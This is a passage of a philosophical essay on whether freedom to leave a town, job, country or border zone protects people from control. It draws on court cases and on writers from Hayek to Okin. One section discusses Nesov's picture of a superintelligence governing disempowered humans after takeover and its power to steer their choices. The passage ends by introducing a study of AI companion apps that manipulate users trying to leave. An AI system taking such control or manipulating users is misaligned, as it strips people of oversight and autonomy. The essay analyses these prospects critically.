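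| Rent reviewed tenant by tenant | Yes | Whatever he minds less than a higher rent or a move |
| Ten days' notice, no reason needed | Yes | Whatever he minds less than eviction |

She does control when people turn their music off, as the Baptist lawmaker controls where people are on Sunday. Few residents would mind, because it is a small matter and leaves them free to do nearly everything else they care about. On the fourth view, we should ask both whether people's choices follow the setter's wishes and how much of their lives those choices cover. A rule about music and a rule about worship may be equally effective at directing people's choices but cover very different amounts of their lives.

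The notice clause is the most dangerous, because the owner can use it in response to anything a tenant does, including things she didn't foresee when she wrote the lease. If she gave it up and set rents by a published formula, she would lose most of her control over individual residents. Leaving would be no easier, since the houses, the neighbours and the cost of a removal van would be the same. This is the best evidence for the fourth view, because it shows that the amount of control can change a great deal without any change in how easy it is to leave.

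The test also shows what evidence is missing from the story of the Baptist clergyman in Pullman, whose congregation left him after he spoke up for an evicted family. The members were following what they took to be the company's wishes if they would have stayed had they believed it didn't mind, but not if they left because they disliked the sermon.

This kind of evidence is hard to get. An inspector can find out in a morning whether a town's residents are allowed to leave and what they would lose by leaving. To apply Dennett's test, he has to know what the owner would have done if she had wanted something else, and she may not tell him the truth. In practice he would probably look at what her leases let her do and how she treated the last few people who annoyed her.

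### Who closed the way out

In Hayek's example, the second spring may dry up, which raises the question of whether it matters that the owner of the other spring didn't block it. An American court case raised a similar question about a man on a bus.

Terrance Bostick was travelling from Miami to Atlanta when two police officers boarded his bus during a stop in Fort Lauderdale. They had no particular reason to suspect him. They checked his ticket and identification and asked to search his luggage, where they found cocaine. The law treated a person as seized by the police if a reasonable person in his position would not have felt free to leave. The Florida Supreme Court held that Bostick had been seized, since the bus was about to depart and he might have been stranded without his bags if he got off.

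In *Florida v. Bostick* (1991), the United States Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. Justice O'Connor reasoned for the majority that Bostick wouldn't have felt free to leave the bus even if the police had never boarded it. His confinement was the natural result of choosing to travel by bus, so it didn't show that the police had coerced him. She thought the right question was whether a reasonable passenger would have felt free to refuse the officers' requests or otherwise end the encounter, and the Court sent the case back to the Florida courts to decide that. Justice Marshall objected in dissent that the police chose buses precisely because passengers find it so hard to get away from officers on board.

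Hayek has an argument much like the majority's. He thinks an action that leaves a person in a desperate position affects her freedom no more than a fire or a flood would, if its purpose wasn't to make her do anything. In his view, the only man willing to employ a woman does not coerce her, even if she has to accept a miserable wage. This is hard to reconcile with the oasis example, where he calls the owner coercive even though nature closed the second spring. The two might be consistent if coercion lies in how someone uses a person's predicament, whatever caused it. Hayek suggests this when he says that in times of acute unemployment, an employer may use the threat of dismissal to get things from workers that were never part of their contracts.

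Dennett's definition supports that reading. Suppose the owner of the good spring had filled the other one with sand. The settlers would have a further grievance against her, and she would probably mean to take advantage of them, but she could get no more out of them than if the other spring had dried up by itself. Who removed the alternative matters a great deal to who is to blame, but it doesn't affect how much control the owner has afterwards.

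If that is right, both sides in *Bostick* had a point. A passenger's confinement doesn't show that the police control him, and they may still be able to control him by exploiting it. What matters is whether he can say no and be left in peace. The majority's question is about a small exit of its own, from the conversation instead of the bus. Someone who can't leave a place may still be able to get out of reach of a particular person in it. (The case was about constitutional limits on the police, so it can't settle what control is.)

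### A superintelligence as physics

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the long-term prospects of people living alongside AI, thinks that even a superintelligence could govern people without coercing them. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he assumes that if humanity has a future, it will be under superintelligent governance, whether AI systems took over or people succeeded in aligning them. He compares this governance to the laws of physics, which people obey in the smallest detail even though "physics doesn't coerce human will".

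Nesov argues that a superintelligence pursues whatever aims it has, and that non-coercion could be one of them. Such a system would start from the world as it found it. It would let people keep some autonomy because they already existed, without asking whether they were the best thing to make out of the available matter. People would still make their own decisions and live with the consequences, and they wouldn't all have to share the same values. Nesov also recognizes the danger that solving too many of their problems might leave them without meaningful challenges.

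This seems right as an argument that such a world is possible, but Nesov expects a less appealing one, in which people live very well on a tiny share of the universe's resources and have no prospect of getting more. He says this would stop anyone from growing to the level of the systems in charge. The comparison with physics is weaker here, because nobody chose the speed of light, while the system would have chosen how much matter to give people and could have chosen differently. A share fixed permanently would be much like one of Hayek's general laws. If the system instead gave people more whenever they did as it liked, the share would be more like a lease with ten days' notice.

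The two kinds of setter differ more deeply in what they know. Hayek's lawmaker can't use a general rule to steer a particular person, because she doesn't know what he will do with it. Hayek remarks that there would be little case for liberty if people were omniscient. A superintelligence could undermine his argument without being omniscient, if it could predict fairly well how each person would respond to each set of conditions it might impose. In the notation above, it would know *f* for everyone, so in choosing *c* it would knowingly choose *f*(*c*) as well. It would foresee how even a rule that named no one would affect each person.

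A superintelligence could foresee every choice people make without steering them, if it set the conditions for reasons that had nothing to do with which choices they made. A father who knows that his daughter will pick chocolate over vanilla may offer her both simply because the shop sells both. He would have offered both even if he had wanted her to pick vanilla.

But the father's restraint and the system's both depend on what they want. A lease or a court could take control away from the town's owner, but perhaps nothing outside a superintelligence could stop it. It could then get nearly any choice it wanted from anyone, even if it never would. Gravity has no such power. So Nesov's system would act on people as physics does, but because it would still have the power to control their choices, a republican would again see a kind master.

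Nesov might answer that an aim can be so stable that it is as dependable as a law of nature. He supposes that AI systems might become competent enough to prevent any drift in their own values indefinitely. If people could know this about a system, the difference between "won't" and "can't" would matter much less to them in practice. The pious owner's settlers worry that she might lose her faith, but people would have no comparable worry about the system. Their freedom would still depend entirely on the system having the right aims to begin with.

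### Causes with and without aims

The comparison with physics assumes that a cause with aims and a cause without them can leave people equally free. The philosopher Derk Pereboom makes nearly the same assumption and draws a much gloomier conclusion. His *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism* restates what philosophers call the *manipulation argument*, which compares actions that manipulators bring about with actions that follow from a deterministic past. In its best-known version a man called Plum kills a man called White for selfish reasons, in four different cases:

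1. Neuroscientists operate on Plum's brain by remote control. Shortly before he decides, they press a button that makes his reasoning selfish, knowing that he will then kill White.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and this leads him to kill White.
3. The strict training of Plum's home and community gave him the same habits of reasoning, with the same result.
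4. Plum grew up normally in a world where earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything that happens, including his decision.

In each case Plum acts on his own desires, can respond to reasons, and feels no compulsion. Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not to blame in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next is big enough to make him blameworthy. He concludes that Plum isn't to blame in the fourth case either, and that if the world is deterministic, neither is anyone else. Pereboom reasons from the manipulators to physics, the opposite direction from Nesov, who reasons from the harmlessness of physics to the possible harmlessness of a superintelligence.

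Compatibilists, who think that people can be free and responsible in a deterministic world, can resist the argument by finding a difference between the cases. *The Compatibilist Case for Free Will and Personal Responsibility* finds it between agents and everything else. Past events cause what people do, but the past isn't an agent that can anticipate their actions and try to frustrate or direct them. The paper quotes Dennett saying that the past doesn't control anyone because "there's no feedback to the past". On this account, the neuroscientists with the button control Plum, but the deterministic world of the fourth case doesn't.

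Pereboom replies by imagining a machine that formed by pure chance, with no designer, and did to Plum's brain exactly what the neuroscientists did. The machine isn't an agent, yet Plum seems no more to blame than before. This is a strong point about blame, but it doesn't show that the machine controls Plum. If it had no aims, nobody was getting him to do anything. The two cases therefore differ in who is in control, whether or not they differ in who is responsible. So the compatibilists' distinction still helps settle when a setter controls people, even if Pereboom is right about everything else.

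The distinction counts against treating a superintelligence like physics, since it could anticipate people and physics can't. The second case makes matters worse, because those neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life and may never have touched him again. They get no feedback, so by the standard of the drone pilot they seem to have thrown a stone and walked away. But feedback matters to a pilot because she can't predict gusts of wind. Someone who could predict the whole flight could land the stone wherever she liked without correcting it. If a superintelligence could predict people that well, its leaving them alone for years would be little evidence that it hadn't been steering them, since it could have done all the steering when it set the conditions.

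Dennett has two suggestions that might help people in this position. In a debate with the philosopher Gregg Caruso, he said that someone who learned about a neurosurgeon's tampering would no longer be under the surgeon's control, presumably because that person could then correct for it. In the 2019 lecture, he advised people to keep their thinking private from anyone who would turn them into puppets. Both suggestions help against a manipulator who relies on secrecy or on what people let slip, but they help much less against one that has already allowed for how people will react when they find out and can infer their thoughts from their behavior.

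## Whether leaving one environment means leaving them all

A worker who dislikes her boss can often resign, but she will usually have another boss in her next job. Karl Marx pointed out in *Wage Labour and Capital* (1849) that a worker can leave any particular capitalist when he likes, but he can't leave all the people who buy labour and still survive. Likewise, a tenant who leaves one landlord needs another, and an emigrant has to live in some other country.

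These people can leave any one environment, but they can't leave the kind of rule that all the environments share. The result of the exit test depends on which freedom it requires. The worker isn't controlled if she only has to be able to leave her present boss, but she may be controlled if she has to be able to leave bosses altogether.

### One sovereign for another

In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argues against the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. His first objection, much like Hume's, is that starting again with nothing in a foreign country is too poor an alternative to make staying a free choice. His second would hold even if moving were easy. Someone who emigrates exchanges one sovereign for another, and "he has no choice to be free from sovereigns altogether". Locke's emigrants could look for land that nobody governed,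 but very little remains. Outside Antarctica, the best-known example is Bir Tawil, about 2,000 square kilometres of desert between Egypt and Sudan that neither country claims.

Dworkin was writing about legitimacy, and his objection is weaker when the question is control. A Norwegian who moves to Canada exits fully, because the Norwegian government doesn't set the conditions in Canada. If moving is little trouble for him, Norway can't get him to do anything he would mind more than moving, unless every country that would admit him also requires it, as with obeying the police. But no government decided that all the others would have police, and none could change that.

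The position is different if governments act together. In October 2021 more than 130 of them agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits. If they all keep to the agreement, a company that would once have moved to avoid a tax has fewer places to go. If each government had chosen 15 per cent independently, the company might have paid the same amount, but nobody could have raised the rate everywhere by deciding to. The more closely governments coordinate, the more they resemble a single setter with a very large territory.

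### Effects that reach people who have left

People may also leave an organisation and still have to live with what it does. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman discusses *public goods*, such as national defence, which everyone in a community consumes whether or not they want to. He points out that there are also public evils, since one person's idea of a good defence policy may be another's idea of a disaster. Hirschman thinks nobody in the community fully exits from these goods and evils. A mother can take her children out of a bad state school, for example, but the family will still live among people it taught.

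This gives unhappy members a reason to stay that is unrelated to the cost of moving. If the school will get worse without the mother, and she will suffer as a result, she may do better to stay and complain. It also gives people who have left a reason to keep complaining. An official who resigns over a war still lives in a country at war, and so has a reason to campaign against it.

The mother has escaped the school's authority, and its effects on her aren't control unless somebody can use them to get her to do something. A setter can sometimes do this to people who have left. A government may be unable to arrest a critic who has fled abroad but still able to arrest his parents, and governments have silenced many exiles by threatening relatives at home. Exit protects someone from control only if he gets away from everything the setter could use against him, and that may take more than leaving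 the place.

### Ten people and one key

G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher, showed in *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983) that each member of a group may be free to leave even though they can't all leave. He imagines ten people in a room with one locked door and one key. Any of them could, with some effort, use the key to get out. But a jailer has rigged the door to let only one person through, and after that nobody left inside can open it again. Nobody wants to leave, and nobody would interfere with anyone who tried.

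Each of the ten is free to leave, because the other nine aren't going to reach for the key and she could take it and go. Yet at least nine of them will stay in the room whatever happens. Cohen calls this *collective unfreedom*. Each is free to leave only if the others don't use the same freedom.

If the door stood open, the ten people could stay or leave in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. In Cohen's room only 11 are possible, because either everyone stays or exactly one person leaves. Yet in both rooms, each of the ten could leave, given what the others are actually going to do. Counting how many people could individually leave therefore doesn't distinguish the two rooms.

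Cohen thought British workers were in a similar position. A worker could leave the proletariat, the class of people who must sell their labour to live, by opening a small shop, for example. There were more such openings than workers trying to use them, so he concluded that each worker was free to leave, although they could not all have become shopkeepers. George Brenkert disputed this argument, and Cohen (1985) restated and defended it in *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?*. According to Ehring (2020), in *Are Workers Forced to Work?*, Cohen's analysis supports both sides of the dispute over whether capitalism forces workers to sell their labour, because it implies that workers are forced collectively but need not be forced individually.

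A defender of the exit test can reply that the test needs only this individual freedom, since setters control people and each person in the room can leave. Cohen himself gives an example in which collective unfreedom seems harmless. A hotel with a hundred guests offers a trip on a coach with forty seats, and only thirty guests want to go. The hundred guests couldn't all have gone, but it would be strange for any of them to complain.

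The reply works for the coach because the hotel isn't trying to get anything from its guests, but it fails for the room once the jailer wants something. Suppose he announces that everyone inside must scrub the floor for ten hours a day or go without food. All ten now want the key, one of them gets out, and the other nine scrub. Just before the announcement, each of the ten was free to leave, so the exit test's first claim implied that he controlled none of them. But he already had the power to make nine of them scrub, and a setter can have control without using it. Each person's freedom to leave could at most protect her against a demand he made of her alone, while the others didn't try to leave.

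If the jailer needs all ten people in Cohen's room, the prospect of losing one may be enough to restrain him. But in general an observer has to ask how many people could leave if the setter gave all of them a reason to go. The number who could leave today, when few want to, may be a poor guide. Emigration often resembles Cohen's room because countries admit limited numbers. A citizen who could get a visa when few others are applying may have no chance once half her neighbours have applied.

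### Making a place outside

In *The Consent Theory of Political Obligation* (1987), Harry Beran, who defends consent theory, suggests setting aside a territory with no ruler. People reaching adulthood would become members of the state only if they agreed to. Those who refused could emigrate, secede if enough of their neighbours agreed, or move to this "dissenters' territory" for people unwilling to belong to any state. It is meant to let people live without a ruler, an option Dworkin says nobody has.

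Klosko (1991), in *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation*, thinks Beran's territory for dissenters would make little difference. Beran says little about what it would be like, so it is hard to know whether anyone would choose it. Someone who moved there would still lose home, family, neighbourhood and probably career, as other emigrants do, and would also face the stigma of living among dissenters.

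This criticism rests on a dispute about when a promise binds someone who had no good alternative. Beran compares the new adult to a patient who will die unless a hospital treats him. The patient dislikes the hospital's rules and had no say in them, but if he promises to follow them, he is bound. Klosko agrees, but only because the hospital didn't make him ill. If one of its agents had infected him with a virus that no other hospital could cure, and the hospital then demanded half his income for life, his promise to pay would not bind him. A state that tells an eighteen-year-old to consent or leave has likewise created the predicament in order to get the promise.

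That is a good objection to Beran's theory of obligation, but it doesn't settle whether the state controls the dissenters, just as the oasis owner's control didn't depend on who had closed the second spring. Control depends on how good a life the dissenters' territory would offer, and the state would have a great deal of influence over that. It would choose the land, which could be a swamp, and decide what goods crossed the border and whether dissenters could come back to visit their parents. The territory might not stay free of rulers either, since Nozick argued that people without a state would buy protection from one another until something like a state emerged.

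Secession lets people leave a state without moving house. But Klosko points out that it helps someone only if he lives among a concentrated group of people who object to the government, most of them want to secede, and he is willing to live under the government they set up. *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation*, an essay for Libertarianism.org, quotes the philosopher Allen Buchanan's remark that a secessionist "does not deny the state's political authority as such", only its authority over her group and the territory they occupy. She too leaves one state for another. Beran would let an unhappy minority inside the new state secede in turn, but he mentions secession by individuals or families only briefly.

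Michael Walzer's proposal needs no territory. Young people could decline full citizenship and become "resident aliens at home", giving up their political rights permanently and avoiding military service except in emergencies. Walzer still expects them to obey the law, pay taxes and defend the country against destruction. Klosko replies that these are among a citizen's most important obligations, so people would still owe them after explicitly refusing to consent. If Walzer released them from these duties too, they would enjoy the rule of law and national defence while others provided both.

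One could try to make the arrangement fairer by withholding the state's benefits from those who refuse. Museums and student loans are easy to withhold, but Hirschman's point about public goods becomes a practical obstacle with defence, because an army that keeps invaders out protects everyone living in the country. The most plausible scheme Klosko considers, which he calls "Hobbes's choice", would have to restrict how far people who refuse may defend themselves, and he rejects it for that reason.

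In *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003), Michael Otsuka argues that consent through residence could bind people, even where leaving was difficult, if everyone had a fair share of the world's resources to live on outside any political society. Shares are fair when they are equally advantageous, so someone who could do less with land would receive more of it. Hume's peasant stays because he owns nothing and has nowhere to go. A fair share would give him a real alternative, so his staying might count as consent.

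This deals with poverty better than a dissenters' territory does, but a fair share may still be worth little to a person on his own. The world has about 1.8 hectares of land per person, including deserts and ice sheets. Someone living on a plot that size would depend on his neighbours for roads, medicine and very likely water. Otsuka expects most people to join political societies, which he pictures alongside "monities" that have only one member. He thinks a governing body above them would have to settle disputes and keep the shares fair. Nobody could leave that body's territory, so people in monities would still have a sovereign, although one with much less to decide.

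### What other countries would have to do

Most people who want to leave a country would be content to live in another one if it let them in. A right to emigrate usually binds only a person's own government, which must not obstruct their leaving. Daniel Sharp argues in *The Right to Emigrate* (2023) that such a right does little unless other governments have duties too.

Sharp builds on Kolodny's idea that an inequality in power is less bad if people can escape it, and applies that idea even to good democracies, whose officials have far more power than the people they govern. He doesn't think being able to leave makes the inequality acceptable, because people also have a claim to live as equals where they are.

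He distinguishes this from an interest in having plenty of places to go. Suppose Canada justly annexed the United States and banned emigration at the same time. Canadians would have far more room to move, yet Sharp thinks that in one respect the ban would be as bad as if Canada had kept its old borders. They could go to Texas, but they couldn't get away from the Canadian government. This seems right, and it suggests that someone applying the exit test should count setters rather than places.

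Sharp considers Kolodny's version of Dworkin's difficulty, that emigrants escape a particular state but not state power as such. He replies that being unable to escape one particular person's power is in one way worse than having to be under somebody's. He adds that people who can credibly threaten to leave have more leverage, even if the next country would dominate them just as much, because they may want to leave for better wages or weather. And some countries are worse than others, so a person who moves from a dictatorship to a democracy has escaped a good deal, though she still has a government.

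These replies are convincing as long as the countries are independent of one another and will let her in. Sharp uses an analogy with American slavery to explain why admission concerns other countries. A slaveholder's power depended partly on strangers who caught and returned people who had run away. Similarly, governments that turn migrants back at the border help make it hard for them to escape the government they are leaving. Sharp recognises that some will deny that outsiders can be part of a power relationship, but he thinks it is enough that they knowingly help to cause it.

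Sharp argues that countries have a duty to set up a system together that gives everyone at least one decent place to go, but he doesn't conclude that people may enter any country they choose. An offer of admission to North Korea wouldn't count as decent. He thinks moving would still be too hard for many people under this minimum, so a better system would give them several possible destinations, keep families together and take account of their preferences. Emigrants' home governments should also help by letting them return and by paying for language courses and travel for those who can't afford them.

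A weakness of a duty shared by all countries is that each can say it is waiting for the others. Sharp answers that in the meantime countries should admit substantially more people than they do, perhaps starting with those who have the strongest claims. A government that accepted this would know to admit more people but not how many would be enough, and a person at the border still couldn't point to any one country that owes her entry.

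### Asylum seekers told they could go elsewhere

Courts have had to decide whether asylum seekers kept in a closed area at a border are locked up if the government lets them go back the way they came, or whether that counts as a real way out.

In March 1992 four siblings who had fled Somalia flew from Syria to Paris-Orly airport. The French authorities refused them entry and kept them under police supervision in the airport's international zone and a nearby hotel for 20 days, then sent them back to Syria. The government argued that they had been free to leave at any time, because the zone was closed only on the French side. In *Amuur v France* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights rejected this argument. It reasoned that the possibility of leaving becomes theoretical if no other country offering comparable protection will take people in. Syria was not bound by the Refugee Convention,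 and it had agreed to take the siblings only after negotiations with France.

The same court reached a different result in *Ilias and Ahmed v Hungary* (2019). Two men from Bangladesh had entered Hungary's transit zone at Röszke, a fenced area on the Serbian border, in September 2015. They stayed for 23 days while the authorities rejected their asylum claims. They couldn't go further into Hungary, but they could walk back into Serbia, which was bound by the Refugee Convention, and they were in no immediate danger there. The judges accepted that leaving would have meant giving up the claims in Hungary, and that the men might not have got a proper hearing in Serbia. They still held that Hungary had not deprived the men of their liberty.

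Six months later, the European Union's Court of Justice considered the same zone in *FMS* (2020). An Afghan couple, and an Iranian man with his young son, had been there for more than a year. Hungary had rejected their asylum claims because they had come through Serbia, and Serbia had refused to take them back. The court held that they were in detention because they could not lawfully leave in any direction. Entering Serbia would have been illegal and could have brought penalties, and they would also have risked losing any chance of refugee status in Hungary.

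| | *Amuur* | *Ilias and Ahmed* | *FMS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The way out** | A flight to Syria | A walk into Serbia | A walk into Serbia |
| **Did it count?** | No | Yes | No |
| **What a real way out required** | A country willing to take them and offer comparable protection | A place they could reach on foot without immediate danger | A place they could enter lawfully without giving up their claim |

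The two courts disagreed about Röszke partly because the human rights court was applying the Convention's guarantee of liberty, while the Court of Justice was applying an EU directive's definition of detention. The people in *FMS* had also waited far longer, and in *R.R. and Others v Hungary* (2021) the human rights court found that Hungary had deprived a family of their liberty by keeping them at Röszke for nearly four months. But the courts also disagreed about what someone may have to give up by leaving. In *Ilias and Ahmed*, the human rights court accepted walking into Serbia as a way out even though it meant losing an asylum claim. In *FMS*, the Court of Justice counted that loss as one reason why walking into Serbia wasn't a way out.

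The reasoning on liberty in *Ilias and Ahmed* is also hard to reconcile with another part of the judgment. The court counted Serbia as a way out for the men, yet it found that Hungary had broken the Convention's ban on inhuman treatment by removing them there without properly checking whether they would be safe from being sent on elsewhere. Liberty and safety are separate rights, as the judges could say, but whether a frightened person can leave depends on what he has reason to expect in the place he would go to.

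### What each view has to answer

Defenders of the plain exit test have to say what a person must be able to leave. Their best answer is that the person must be able to get away from the setter everywhere the setter's conditions apply. That answer lets them treat Dworkin's emigrant as free from control by either government, and it gives the right result about a Canada that stretches to Texas. It doesn't help with Cohen's room, where each person can get away from the jailer entirely, but the jailer still has the power to make nine of them scrub. To handle that case, defenders would have to require that people could still leave if many others wanted to leave too, which is a much harder condition to meet than their original one.

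For republicans, the trouble is that exit cost leaves out anything that every place has in common. Take the resident whose life in the town was worth 100, with an outside option of 70 and a moving cost of 10, so that his exit cost was 40. Suppose that every town now forbids criticism of landlords, which makes life worse for him by 25 wherever he lives. His exit cost is

$$75 - (45 - 10) = 40$$

What he would lose by leaving his town hasn't changed, although he can no longer speak freely anywhere, because the new rule makes staying and leaving worse by the same amount. Republicans could instead measure what he would lose by leaving all the towns for a hut in the woods, which would be a great deal. But they would then have to say who holds the power over him that this larger loss reflects. If the owners agreed on the rule together, they hold it. If each copied the rule from her neighbour, republicans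 face the same dispute as they did over investors who sell a country's bonds without coordinating.

Those who think a share in control can substitute for being able to leave have to explain where people would exercise it. Citizens can vote on their own country's laws but have no vote on whether other countries will admit them. The siblings at Orly had no say in France's decision to keep them out or in Syria's decision to take them back. When more than a hundred governments agree on a tax, each voter has at most a small share in control of one of them. Pettit's conditions might apply to bodies that governments set up together, but a voter's influence, already tiny in one large country, would be even smaller there.

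On the fourth view, which concerns the character of the conditions, what matters is whether anyone could adjust the shared conditions to get people to do what he wanted, not the mere fact that every place has a government. This handles Dworkin's objection well, but the answer depends on who coordinates with whom, and governments and companies may hide that. The view also casts doubt on whether the open gate towards Serbia made people at Röszke free of control. Leaving escapes a setter's wishes only if the setter would rather people stayed. If the Hungarian government wanted asylum seekers to give up and go back, as it plausibly did, those who left through the gate did what it wanted.

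## Whether the environment shapes the wish to leave

An open gate may suit a government that wants people gone, as at Röszke. It can also suit a setter who wants people to stay, as long as nobody inside wants to leave, knows what lies outside or could manage there. The exit test covers only whether the gate is open, but a setter who brings people up, teaches them or keeps them company may have shaped whether they want to leave and whether they would know how.

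### Control that nobody runs from

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner, in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), describes the struggle for freedom as a kind of escape. People get away from things that hurt them, such as cold, infection or a bully, and writers on freedom encouraged them to escape tyrants too. Skinner thought this had worked well against threats and punishment. But rewards also control people, and few people try to escape a reward.

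In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, as summarised by RE:ONLINE, Skinner compares slavery with paid work. A slave worked to avoid what would happen if he stopped, whereas an employer pays a worker so that he will carry on. Skinner counts both as control, though only the slave has an obvious reason to rebel. He also suggests that a government may keep people from defecting, and so within reach of its punishments, by making life more interesting with bread and circuses, sport, gambling and drink.

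His novel *Walden Two* (1948) depicts a community that EBSCO, a reference publisher, describes as happy and run on his principles. No wall or guard keeps the members in. Their founder, Frazier, tells visitors that members do what they want to do, so there is "no restraint and no revolt", but he and his planners have arranged what members want. The community's sheep stay behind a piece of string where an electric fence once stood. Most of the flock were born after the fence came down, but they keep away from the string because the older sheep do.

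Walden Two passes the exit test easily, and Skinner is surely right that rewards can hold people whom threats would drive out. But his idea of control is too broad to help much. In a later passage, reproduced in the blog post *question of control* (2012), he writes that "we cannot choose a way of life in which there is no control". If everything that influences behaviour is control, the word can't distinguish a framing environment from a controlling one. California's climate rewards people for staying there, but nobody controls them with it. On Dennett's narrower definition, someone who sets rewards controls people through them only if she could vary the rewards to get different conduct, as Frazier's planners could.

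Noam Chomsky complained in The New York Review of Books that Skinner's science supports no particular conclusion about how people should live. If freedom and dignity are outdated beliefs, he asked, what objection could there be to tight controls imposed for a culture's survival? Skinner's answer relied partly on *countercontrol*, his term for what people do to resist whoever controls them. His examples include defecting from a government, resigning and playing truant, which are all ways of leaving. But he said people do these things when control hurts or exploits them, so a planner who used only pleasant methods might meet very little resistance.

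The French philosopher Gilles Deleuze thought that societies were moving away from confinement. His *Control and Becoming* contrasts prisons, factories and barracks with newer arrangements that rely on continuous control and instant communication. In a 1987 lecture quoted on the website Aphelis, he gave the example of a highway, which confines nobody but lets motorists travel endlessly and "freely" while "being perfectly controlled".

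Highway planners choose the junctions and the speed limit, but they don't choose where drivers go, so it seems much too strong to say that drivers are "perfectly" controlled. A highway probably affects people more over thirty years than on any one journey. Families buy houses that only a car can reach, shops follow them, and their children grow up expecting to drive. By then hardly anyone wants to do without the road, even if no planner intended this.

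### Wanting what one can get

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster examines how people come to want what they can get. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes, so he decides that they are sour and that he doesn't want them. Elster calls this an *adaptive preference*, one formed by adjusting to the available options. He distinguishes it from learning, as when someone tries both country and city life and finds that she prefers the city, and from deliberately training oneself to like what one can get. The fox's preference changed without his noticing, and it might well change back if he became able to reach the grapes.

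One of Elster's arguments supports the exit test. If someone wants to do a thing and knows he is free to do it or not, necessity can't have produced his want. A tenant who knows he can leave the owner's town isn't staying because of sour grapes about life elsewhere. But this protects him only if he knows he can leave, and he may learn it too late to change what he wants. Someone who spent forty years behind a locked gate might still want to stay on the day it opened.

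Being able to leave also doesn't rule out other ways of shaping what people want, such as deliberate manipulation. But when people resign themselves to their situation, Elster warns against assuming that their rulers caused this merely because the rulers benefit. People can talk themselves into contentment without help. A resident's contentment is therefore poor evidence of whether the setter shaped what they want.

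Setters have often relied on that sort of evidence. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) recalls that slaveholders in the American South defended slavery by claiming that enslaved people were happy. Northern visitors who heard them singing in the fields thought so too. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that "slaves sing most when they are most unhappy". Krook concludes that people deprived of freedom can't be truly happy, but the republican objection to a kind master holds even if they can.

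### Girls who may leave

Susan Moller Okin's "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" (2002) applies this worry to cultural and religious groups. Many liberals would let such groups treat their members unequally as long as the members may leave. Okin argues that girls in some of these groups have a formal right to leave that they can't realistically use. They may get less schooling than their brothers, or schooling that prepares them only for marriage and motherhood. They may marry very young, to someone their parents chose. Their families may also raise them to be so obedient, and to think so little of themselves, that leaving hardly occurs to them.

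Okin's argument combines obstacles to leaving that need different remedies. A girl who wants to leave but can't read needs lessons, and one who doesn't know that the law would protect her needs information. The remedy is much less obvious for a girl who has the skills and the information but can't imagine wanting to go. Okin adds that even a realistic chance of leaving wouldn't be enough, because a woman shouldn't have to give up her family and her religion to get fair treatment.

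Kukathas would let groups run themselves as they like if members are free to leave. He accepts that leaving may be very hard for some people, but he holds that a woman is free to leave if nobody stops her, no matter how much she would lose or how unlikely she is to think of leaving. He also distrusts giving a state the power to correct such groups, a worry with much historical support. For much of the twentieth century, for example, Australian governments took Aboriginal children from their families, partly to bring them up like white Australians.

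A more general objection to Okin is that every upbringing shapes what people want. The daughter of two secular professors in Boston has a legal right to join an Amish farming community, but she speaks no Pennsylvania Dutch, has never harnessed a horse, and would find the idea absurd. Her parents have made that life about as unavailable to her as their own is to an Amish girl. If the Amish girl's upbringing counts as capture for this reason, then so does everyone else's.

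The two girls do differ in one way that matters for control. The professors' daughter can't easily become Amish, but she can get away from her parents' authority in many other ways, and her schooling will help with most of them. The Amish girl can get away from her elders only by entering the world her upbringing left her unprepared for. Control depends on whether an upbringing makes it harder to escape the people who provided it, which is a separate question from how many ways of life it leaves open.

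### Telling education from capture

The resident of the owner's town leaves once life there is worth less than his outside option minus the 10 he loses by moving. The table shows how different lessons would change the worst treatment he would accept if he had grown up there and the owner had run the school.

| What the school taught him | Life inside | Outside option, as he sees it | Worst he will accept |
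|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that matters here | 100 | 70 | 60 |
| A trade that is in demand everywhere | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| To love the town's own festivals | 120 | 70 | 60 |
| Only skills that are useful in the town | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| That outsiders will despise him, which is false | 100 | 50 | 40 |

All of these lessons shape him, but only the last two let the owner treat him worse without losing him. They keep him there as an exit fee of 20 would, but without his noticing. So one might say that teaching becomes capture when it makes someone willing to accept worse treatment from his teacher, unless it does so only by telling him the truth. The exception is needed because a school that warns children about cholera in the next town also, and rightly, makes leaving look worse.

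The criterion has some practical use. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court let Amish parents keep their children out of school after the eighth grade. The majority considered children who might later leave the community, and saw no sign that their practical training and habits of hard work would be inadequate outside it. Justice Douglas, partly dissenting, worried that a child kept out of high school might be permanently shut out of the modern world. Both opinions treated the child's prospects outside the community as relevant.

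The criterion works less well for religion. Parents who teach that people who leave the faith will go to hell make leaving look terrible, but they believe they are telling the truth. To apply the criterion, somebody would have to decide whether the parents are right, which is the sort of judgement the exit test was meant to avoid.

It also fails if the school changes what the resident objects to. Informing on his brother would once have made him worse off by 50. After ten years of lessons about civic duty, it might make him worse off by only 5, and he would do it gladly. The last column would stay the same. This problem led Nozick to exclude worlds whose creators design the inhabitants' wants.

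John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) argues, roughly, that a desire is a person's own if she would not have resisted the way she acquired it, had she paid attention to what was happening. A man would probably be appalled to discover that his sense of civic duty came from lessons the owner wrote to recruit informers, but someone who learned to love music from a teacher who wanted her to love it probably wouldn't be.

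A thorough enough education also shapes how people judge that education. Christman therefore requires that nothing in someone's upbringing has impaired her ability to reflect on it. That is the right requirement, but people can't easily check whether they meet it when one setter provides all their teachers. They are more likely to notice capture if some of what they know comes from someone the setter doesn't control.

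### Apps that answer a goodbye

Most environments that shape the wish to leave do so over years, in ways that are hard to observe. An AI companion app, which offers conversation with an artificial friend or partner, can try to change a user's mind within seconds of her saying she is leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six popular apps responded to goodbyes.

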